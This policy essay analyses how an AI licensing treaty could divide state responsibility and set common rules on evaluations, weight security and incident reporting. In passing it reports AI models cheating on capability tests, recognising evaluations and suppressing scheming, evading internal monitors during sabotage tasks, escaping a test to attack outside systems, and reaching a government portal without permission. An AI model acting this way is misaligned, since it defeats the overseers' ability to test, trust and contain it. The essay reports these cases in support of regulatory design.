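The simplest solution is to make one state responsible for licensing each project, so that the developer cannot receive contradictory orders. The treaty would have to define which state that is. The Outer Space Treaty requires authorization by the "appropriate State" but does not define the term. The place where the developer's managers and researchers work would be a better test than the place of incorporation, since moving hundreds of specialists is harder than registering a company. But if the responsible state licenses anyone who applies, no other state has a duty to act.

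Under the second solution, several states take part and one leads. In the three-state case, A would lead because the staff and the test results are there. To avoid three copies of the same review, the treaty could divide the subject matter:

- A examines the developer and its safety evaluations.
- B examines the physical security of the data centre, and checks A's licence before training begins.
- C sets conditions for the model's use on its territory.

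Each state could then refuse a licence only on its own subject. This takes longer and shows sensitive information to more governments. The states would also dispute where one's subject ends and the other's begins, for example if B thought A's evaluations were too weak to justify training in B's territory. B would need at least a right to suspend the training run while the two states consulted.

A residual duty would require any party able to stop an unlicensed project to do so. The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking is a precedent from criminal law. It requires a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory to extradite the person or submit the case for prosecution, even if the hijacking happened elsewhere. The residual duty would close the gap that arises when A and B each hold the other responsible. It also fits the World Internet Conference's recommendation to divide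 responsibilities according to actors' actual control, access to information and ability to respond.

The residual duty would work poorly on its own, however. Five states might all be "able to act", and each could wait for another. Their powers would also differ, since B can switch off the computers but C can only try to block access to a service. The treaty would have to set an order and a deadline. For example, the lead state might have three days to act before the duty passed to whichever state hosts the computers.

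The strongest design combines a lead state with a fallback duty on host states. A clause could read: "No party shall allow a training run above the line in force to begin on its territory unless the lead state has licensed it or, where there is no lead state, the party has done so itself." B's automatic approvals would then not matter as long as A licensed properly. If A were not a party, B would have to examine the application or turn the developer away.

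The clause depends on B being able to recognise a large training run and being willing to lose a customer. It does nothing if A and B both stay outside the treaty. C could then only set conditions on access to its own market, as the EU does, and that would do little about a model its owner never released.

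## Evaluations, security and incident reports: which criteria are ready to be made common

Suppose A, B and C agree that A will license the developer's training run in B. They still have to write the annex setting out what A must require of the developer. Most proposals cover evaluations, security and incident reports. For each, the drafters need to know whether two competent regulators, examining the same developer under the same clause, would reach the same result. If they wouldn't, the clause doesn't set a common standard.

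### Pass marks on capability tests

An annex could forbid the release of any model that scores above a set number on a test of dangerous capabilities. Developers seldom bind themselves this way. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, but singled out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on benchmark scores. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

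In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

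| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose the annex barred the release of models with a horizon above 24 hours. A regulator using METR's standard method would license GPT-5.6 Sol, and one that excluded the runs in which the model cheated would refuse it. Neither would be making a mistake. The annex could prescribe the standard method, but the interval around that method's estimate also includes 24 hours. METR called none of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

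A harness, the program that presents the task to a model and controls what it can remember between steps, can matter as much as the scoring. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when the harness let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations, and still scored 96.7 per cent on that harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

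OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the problem in July, but the mistake is still easy to make. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how journalists, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, a figure from the other harness.

ARC Prize now reports separately labelled results from a common harness and the developer's own harness, because the first allows fair comparison between models and the second shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. A licensing regulator should care more about the higher figure, since someone planning an attack will use the best tools available. But no evaluator can be sure it has found the best harness. ARC Prize's puzzles do not measure danger, though a test of hacking skill would probably have the same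 weakness.

### Models that recognise a test

A licence also depends on the model behaving the same way after a test as during it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was ranked as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers did best in its family.

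Even this measurement depends on the choice of transcripts and questions. Which model had produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the tested models' answers, enough to change their ranking. Questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicated the phenomenon in 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness the testers measured.

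A model that recognises a test need not act differently in it, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models did. Other evidence suggests that some do. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour. They define the gap as

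*evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in ordinary use*

In a worked example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the safety limit is 10 per cent, so it appears to pass. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 per cent, well over the limit. More testing of the same kind would not reveal this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that two models can have identical average scores but completely different gaps between their behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

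The problem mainly weakens clean results, which are what licence applicants submit. If evaluators catch a model doing something dangerous, they have shown that it can, but a clean result is much weaker evidence when the model could have suppressed the behaviour. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

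### What evaluators can share without a score

A treaty can still set common rules for how evaluations are run, what access evaluators get, what is published, and the duty to wait for the result.

For the procedure, the annex could list what every test report must record:

- the harness, and the time and tools the model had
- how the testers treated cheating
- whether they looked for signs that the model recognised the test.

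It could also require results from both a common harness and the developer's strongest one. Regulators in A and C would then have the same facts, though they might still judge the report differently.

Access is easy to check, because the evaluator either received an item or did not. The access METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasonable starting point. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. But METR warned that testing before release can't show whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems. A common term should therefore also give evaluators some access between releases.

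Current practice is uneven. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its use of outside testers. It gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Mistral came last, although the EU has the most developed rules.

The clearest need is for a rule on publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review covered confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight. A treaty could let the developer remove technical secrets, with the regulator settling disputes, but give it no say over the evaluator's conclusions.

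The duty to stop is the hardest of the four. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would not let the government's evaluators block a release, and if the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A treaty minimum could reverse the second rule by barring release until the evaluator has reported and the regulator has decided in writing. This needs no pass mark, but regulators would still have to judge whether a worrying report should lead to refusal, and competent ones would sometimes disagree. They would disagree less if doubt counted against release. OpenAI has already treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

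### Security levels for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. A clause requiring "appropriate security" would have the same weakness as one requiring "adequate testing", so the treaty needs a common scale. The best candidate is in RAND (2024), a report by an American research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts. The report defines five levels by the attackers a system should withstand, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

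| Level | Should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
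| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Two regulators would therefore probably agree on whether a developer met SL2, and usually on SL3, though RAND warns that its lists are not a compliance regime.

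Developers' own statements are hard to place on the RAND scale. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aimed to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes, a goal close to SL3. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2, general information security certificates not tied to a RAND level. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels aligned with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do.

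Outside estimates of companies' security conflict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* claimed in July 2025 that no company met SL3, while *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly that level. Companies may have improved in between, but neither estimate is based on a published inspection. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. A treaty clause limited to the theft of model weights would not cover such a breach.

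An inspector could establish several facts without judging a company's whole defence: where every copy of the weights is, who can reach them, whether the logs contain the required approvals, and what an outside team managed to break into. Stray copies need particular attention because one badly guarded copy undoes the protection of the rest. In *Security*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker, who led the writing of a draft SL5 standard, said that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That would put a developer below SL2 on RAND's scale.

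Inspectors can also measure the limit on outgoing data. As an illustration, take a model of 2 terabytes behind a link that can carry 1 megabyte a second:

*2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days*

A thief would have to go unnoticed for over three weeks. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, because some thought it would seriously obstruct legitimate work.

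The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is not ready to become a minimum standard. It aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right protections. It leaves open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help.

Protecting only the weights would also leave the developer's know-how exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation can be enough to pass on a training method, and proposes a separate five-level scale for this kind of secret.

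### Containing agents under test

Most of RAND's measures keep people away from the model rather than containing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. A treaty that required capability tests but not containment would create more opportunities for this to happen.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company isolated training and tests more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools, with staff on call who can stop a task. It paused work that did not yet comply. The annex could require the same in general terms: no route from a test to outside systems unless the evaluator has approved it, continuous monitoring, and a named person able to shut the test down. These duties should also cover outside evaluators.

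Regulators could agree on whether a network connection exists or whether anyone was on duty, but they would find it harder to agree on whether the monitoring works. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to perform certain sabotage tasks. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such a model.

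### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

An incident clause has to define an incident, set a reporting deadline and name who receives the report. Three sets of rules already do this. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act.

| Rule | What counts | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
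| California, Senate Bill 53 | Access to or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
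| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's list since the 2026 amendments | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

California defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's June blueprint presents the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as an emerging consensus. There is little consensus on reporting deadlines, since New York allows a fifth of the time California does.

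The deadlines also start at different moments. In the EU and California, the clock starts when a developer becomes aware of or discovers the incident, and in New York when it determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates an event for a month before classifying it could therefore report within 72 hours of that decision but a month after learning of the event. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such a sequence, with triage and investigation before a decision on whether to report, and sets no deadlines of its own.

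### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. We assume that OpenAI noticed the access the day it happened and that nobody was harmed. If OpenAI noticed later, every deadline below falls later by the same amount.

Under the EU code, the reporting deadline depends on the category of incident. Access alone does not disrupt critical infrastructure, so the two-day deadline would not apply. If the agent broke through the portal's protections, the event might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a report would be due by 23 June. The company could argue that a break-in without damage is not serious.

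California would probably not have required a report. The event caused no death or injury, so it would have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in force. Its definition is close to California's, so it probably would not have required a report either. If the event had qualified under New York's law, the report would have been due on 21 June.

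None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A report would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or, from 2027, New York. A duty to notify affected states is the clearest thing a treaty could add. The developer would report to the state that licensed it, and that state would have, say, one day to inform any state whose systems or residents the incident had affected. With the three-day limit in the sample grade 3 clause, Australia would have known by 22 June.

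That works only if the event counts as an incident. A definition based on harm excludes most near misses, which regulators could learn from before anyone dies. OpenAI's June blueprint is also narrow, but in a different way, because its general reporting duty covers "deployed models". Under that wording, the July escape from a test would not have counted.

An event-based definition would be easier to apply. For example, it could require a developer to report whenever its model, released or not, gets past an access control on a system the model has no permission to enter. Two regulators could each check the logs to see whether this had happened, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. This definition would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so regulators would need a simple severity scale to decide which to read first.

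### Which to write down first

Incident reports are the most ready to be made common. States already set deadlines and name recipients for them, and an event-based definition would let regulators apply the rule consistently. Security comes next, with a minimum of about SL3 and a list of facts to inspect. Evaluations come last if the annex is to contain a pass mark, but the rules on access and publication are about as ready as incident reports.

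Dean Ball worries that the field will outgrow early standards within months, and this worry fully applies to pass marks. On the same ARC Prize harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and its successor scored 62.7 per cent. Test procedures can also become outdated. METR valued its access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, but OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its own. The annex should therefore give evaluators access to whatever the developer's own monitors can see, rather than specify one kind of record.

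Delay can also lock in poor security. Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers cannot add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice, so a data centre designed without them today will stay vulnerable for years. That is a good reason to settle requirements for new sites early, but not to fix a detailed list of products. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own weak points.

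The danger with incident reports is that states will copy California's narrow definition because it is already law. A party could still demand wider reports from its own developers, but it could not rely on receiving them from anyone else. Singapore's suggested pilot would be useful if it collected near misses. With the narrow definition, the participating states might receive almost no reports and conclude that there was little to share.

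## Citing outside technical standards in an AI licensing duty

A drafter who wants every AI licence to contain the same security rule can put the technical detail in one of three places. The treaty text gives it the firmest legal footing, but most amendments then need a new round of ratification. An annex is quicker to change if a technical body can amend it, as in aviation and shipping, but that body needs people who can write the rule. The third option is incorporation by reference, which means citing a standard that someone else will keep up to date, as shipping does for hull strength.

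Citing an outside standard is the option that takes the least work, and states that never join the treaty can cite the same standard in their own laws. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, encourage governments to do this, so that companies working in several countries face consistent rules. They also point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, so a clause citing only "international standards" would give a regulator very little guidance.

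### Static and dynamic citation

A static citation fixes the edition, and a dynamic one follows the publisher's revisions:

- Static: "The developer shall protect the model's weights as Standard X, 2026 edition, requires."
- Dynamic: "The developer shall protect the model's weights as Standard X requires, in the edition its publisher has most recently issued."

Suppose the publisher finds a flaw in its rule on remote access and corrects it in 2028. Under the static clause, a developer in B can lawfully keep the flawed system until the parties amend the clause. Under the dynamic clause, the developer must change the system at once, although B's legislature has never seen the new text.

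If the publisher withdraws the standard, the static clause still requires the 2026 edition, but nobody maintains it and auditors stop training people to check it. The dynamic clause no longer has a current edition to refer to, so a developer could argue that its duty has lapsed.

Capture of the drafting committee does the most damage under a dynamic clause. If companies gained control and removed the rule that two people must approve access to the weights, every party's licences would become weaker without a vote. A static clause would keep the old rule, but it would not help if companies already controlled the committee when it wrote the first edition.

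The EU uses static citation but updates its list often. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed standards for digital product passports (electronic records attached to goods), each with its year, such as EN 18216:2026. When a revised standard for construction products replaces an old one, the Commission's decision must set a period during which manufacturers may use either. For general product safety, the Commission confirms old references or sets a date for their withdrawal. It can refuse to list a standard, as it did with a biobanking standard that lacked a required annex.

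EU law also doesn't oblige companies to follow these standards. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, and other companies may prove compliance in another way. A treaty could copy both features, with a committee of the parties in the Commission's role.

### What a drafter could cite in late 2026

Most of the available documents describe how a company should manage itself, not what its model or data centre must withstand.

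ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities and audit itself. The company sets its own risk criteria, so two certified developers can accept very different risks. Related standards cover impact assessments (ISO/IEC 42005) and the auditors who issue the certificates (ISO/IEC 42006).

The European standards have taken much longer than planned. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. The first, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, more than three years after the request (Digital Policy Alert). Providers that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon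 Scanner*, 2026). But Article 17 concerns high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, so EN 18286 would contribute little to a frontier licence.

The blog adamleonsmith attributes the delay in the standards to a large and diverse committee, limited resources and requirements that no existing international work covered. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the missing standards helped make the original deadline of August 2026 unrealistic for many businesses. The EU has moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

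To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. They would deal with remaining comments in the next edition (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). Several members of the drafting committee warned that the measures to speed up the work could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. The Commission now wants to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). Four years would still be far too slow for a method of testing frontier models.

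The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a licence would cover. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and member states' representatives then judged it adequate. The code requires a developer to define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Its eighth commitment concerns who manages risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment because providers needed help with it. A treaty that cited the code would have to settle whether such interpretations also apply outside the EU.

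Companies write two other sets of documents. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members test models and manage risk. The Appia Foundation began in June 2026 with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts Appia, says Appia will turn existing standards into testing criteria and evaluation guidelines. A company could then pass on its evidence of conformity to customers who build on its model. Appia's work could produce the checkable criteria a minimum standard needs, but it had no finished specifications at launch.

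Among government institutes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes software for running evaluations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the British institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institute's output is therefore more useful for specifying how to run a test than for setting a pass mark.

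| Document | Who writes it | Who votes or approves | Result or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies, one vote each; two thirds of participating members must agree | Process |
| EN 18286 | Experts from industry, public authorities and other groups | European national bodies; the Commission then decides whether to cite it | Process |
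| EU code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | No vote by states on the text; the Commission and member states assess it | Mostly process, with fixed reporting deadlines |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Member companies | Member companies | Descriptions of practice |
| Appia specifications | Members' working groups | Members; no government was a founding member | Planned criteria for assessment |
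| NIST framework, British evaluation software | Government staff, with outside comments | The agency | Process and measurement tools |

Agreement between these documents may prove less than it seems. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Frontier Model Forum and Appia, and takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and a NIST-led consortium.

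### Rules that states did not vote on, and companies did

If a state's law cites a European standard dynamically, so that each new edition applies automatically, European bodies can change that law. Kenya or Japan, for example, would have no vote on the next edition of EN 18286. ISO is more open, but its votes belong to national standards bodies, and the American and British ones are private organisations, so a vote could go against a government that took no part in it.

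Dynamic citation gives the parties no vote on changes to the cited standard and no right to object to them, unless the treaty adds these powers. Parties have both under tacit acceptance in shipping, so the comparison gives limited support to defenders who argue that states consent in advance when they ratify the clause.

Companies also have more people to send to meetings than campaign groups or small governments do. A civil society group complained that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish participants' names or minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The Commission had answered a similar objection in January 2025 by pointing to the two standards bodies' code of conduct (European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)). The European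 Ombudsman investigated and on 27 November 2026 asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Excluding companies would remove most of the expertise, so it is better to have a public body review each standard before giving it legal effect, as the Commission does for the AI Act. Reviewers can easily spot a missing annex, but they must know as much as the drafters to notice that a necessary safeguard was left out. Few people know that much, and they often change roles. Craig Shank, who co-wrote the interoperability report, now directs Appia. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google is a founding member of Appia. The report declares no conflict of interest and appeared seven months before Appia's launch, but a treaty committee would probably have to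 recruit from the same small group.

### Standards behind a paywall

Standards bodies pay for part of their work by selling copies, so a person may have to buy a document to find out how to comply with the law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and the release of nickel. Harmonised standards are written at the Commission's request to support EU law. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

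On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Euronews, 2024). The ruling covers finished standards, but the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman pointed out to the Commission in April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

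Two years after the ruling, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed EN 18286 as a paid download. In October the Commission proposed free online access to standards that support EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* puts these at about 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. If access is free, somebody else must pay the drafters, and a treaty could share that cost among its parties.

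### Constitutional limits

American federal rules may incorporate a private standard only in the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. Later revisions have no effect until the issuing agency adopts them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, made after the United States ratified it. The court warned that treating those decisions as law might mean Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its power to an international body.

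Lawmakers can delegate to a private body if a public authority keeps the final decision. In 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme because the private company running it was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission. The *Meroni* judgment of 1958 set a comparable rule in EU law against giving outside bodies wide discretion. These cases make a dynamic citation risky, but they leave room for a static one that each national regulator adopts by its own decision.

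### The World Trade Organization's softer rule

The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use any relevant international standard "as a basis for" their technical regulations, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The agreement doesn't make any particular standard compulsory. A rule that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

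Peru tested the obligation to base regulations on international standards in a dispute with the EU over sardines. The EU allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard allowed others to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a regulation that contradicts a standard is not based on it. It also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard would have achieved the regulation's aims.

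In another WTO ruling, on tuna labels in 2012, the Appellate Body refused to treat a regional agreement's rules as an international standard because other countries could join only by invitation. Under that reasoning, ISO standards would normally qualify, but the EU code of practice almost certainly would not, because one jurisdiction produced it. Appia's specifications would be open to the objection that its members are companies, not national bodies.

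An AI treaty could borrow the formula by requiring parties to base their licence terms on relevant international standards. States would find that easy to sign, but B could call a demanding standard inappropriate, and C would have to prove otherwise. If ISO/IEC 42001 were the only relevant standard, a developer's government might also complain that C's mandatory outside testing was not based on it. C could reply that a management standard doesn't achieve its safety aim, but it would be better for the treaty to make any cited standard a minimum.

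The WTO rule may not apply to most frontier models, since it covers goods, and a model that people use online looks more like a service. The Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

### A clause on the security of model weights

The clause below combines a result that the parties ratify with static citations that they can update.

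1. No party shall license the training of a frontier model unless the developer protects every copy of its weights against theft by criminal groups and by its own staff.
2. The regulator shall presume that a developer meets paragraph 1 if an independent inspector confirms that it follows a standard listed in the annex, in the edition listed. The presumption ends if evidence shows otherwise.
3. A committee of the parties may list an edition, or set an end date for it, by a two-thirds vote. A listing takes effect after 180 days, except in a party that objects within 90 days. No party may object to an end date.
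4. The committee may list only standards that anyone can read free of charge and whose drafters publish their names, votes and minutes.
5. Paragraph 1 applies even if the annex is empty. A party may demand more.

Every party consented to the result required by paragraph 1 when it ratified the treaty, and each can vote on every edition of the standard. Paragraph 3 excludes objections to end dates because B could otherwise go on accepting an outdated edition for years. An end date adds no duty, since it only removes an easier way to prove compliance.

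Companies could still write the standard, but a weaker edition would have no effect until two thirds of the committee accepted it. The second sentence of paragraph 2 covers faults the committee misses. Suppose B's developer holds an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, and an inspector finds a copy of the weights on an employee's laptop. If the treaty required only the certificate, the developer might keep its licence by recording the fault and promising to fix it. Under paragraph 1, it would not comply until it secured or deleted the copy.

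Paragraph 4 would exclude ISO/IEC 27001 as long as ISO sells it, unless the parties paid for free access. Publishing a security standard need not help thieves, because a developer's floor plans and network settings can stay confidential. The ban on secret drafting is harder to defend for security standards, since some of the best experts work for intelligence agencies and cannot be named. The committee could let them advise it in private but not vote on the text.

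In the United States, a listing would change the law only after the regulator adopted the new edition through its own procedure. That often takes more than 180 days, so American negotiators would probably ask for a longer period. The delay would be tolerable because paragraph 1 would apply throughout.

The annex would probably be empty when the treaty took effect. RAND's security levels come closest to being usable, but they are not a compliance regime. Until the committee found a standard to list, regulators would have to apply paragraph 1 directly and could reach different conclusions about the same data centre.

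## When states should accept each other's AI licences

A developer that has satisfied state A's regulator would rather not repeat the work for state C. C may also want to avoid the repetition, since it wants the model and has few evaluators. How much C risks by relying on A depends on what it accepts from A.

| What C accepts | What C has to trust | What C still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | The laboratory tested properly, and tested the model now on offer | Whether the result is good enough |
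| A finding that the developer meets a standard | The above, plus the assessor's judgement and the standard itself | Whether meeting that standard is enough |
| The licence | All of the above, plus the regulator's readiness to refuse, supervise and withdraw | Nothing, unless the treaty reserves a power |

Suppose an evaluator in state A finds that a model completes 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. State C can accept that number and still keep the model out. If C also accepts A's finding that the developer's safeguards meet a standard, it relies on A's judgement of evidence that C may never see. If C accepts the licence, it also relies on A's future conduct, because A has to notice when the model changes or the developer breaks the licence terms.

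C also has to decide whose rules apply. It can let a laboratory in B test a model against C's rules, which requires trust in the laboratory but not in B's law. If it admits a model because the model meets B's rules, it needs to know that those rules set substantive requirements.

### The three states with and without a minimum

Suppose a treaty requires states A, B and C to accept each other's AI licences but sets no minimum standard for granting them. A's regulator spends ten weeks on an application, while B's approves any completed form in a day. A developer in A can apply to B and be selling in A and C the same week. Once A's other developers notice, A's regulator must either shorten its review or lose applicants. Faveri and colleagues give avoiding this "regulatory venue shopping" as one reason to make national rules overlap.

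With the grade 3 clause added, B could still license models faster than A, but it could no longer skip the independent test. A would still have to admit models licensed by B, as under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, but an outside evaluator would at least have tested them.

The treaty should oblige C to accept licences only from states that have passed a conformity audit, to make sure that B applies the clause. The lead-state rule would also help, because a developer whose staff work in A could not choose B for its licence.

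Alternatively, C could accept no general duty to recognise other countries' licences and make an equivalence determination about each country. If it recognised A's licences and not B's, the developer would have a reason to apply to A. But this works only if developers don't want to lose access to C's market, and C could use the power for purposes unrelated to safety. The European Union has made such determinations for decades, so there is evidence on both problems.

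### Personal data and the two annulments

Companies may send personal data from the EU to another country without special safeguards if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. The other country does not have to offer anything in return, though Japan made a matching decision about the EU on the same day in January 2019.

The United States had no general privacy law, so in 2000 the European Commission approved the Safe Harbour scheme, in which American companies publicly promised to follow certain privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. That November the Commission made thirteen recommendations for repairing the scheme but left it in force. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, holding that protection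 abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU.

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. The Court annulled it in July 2020, finding that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, and the Court gave them no transition period. A third arrangement has applied since July 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case appealed.

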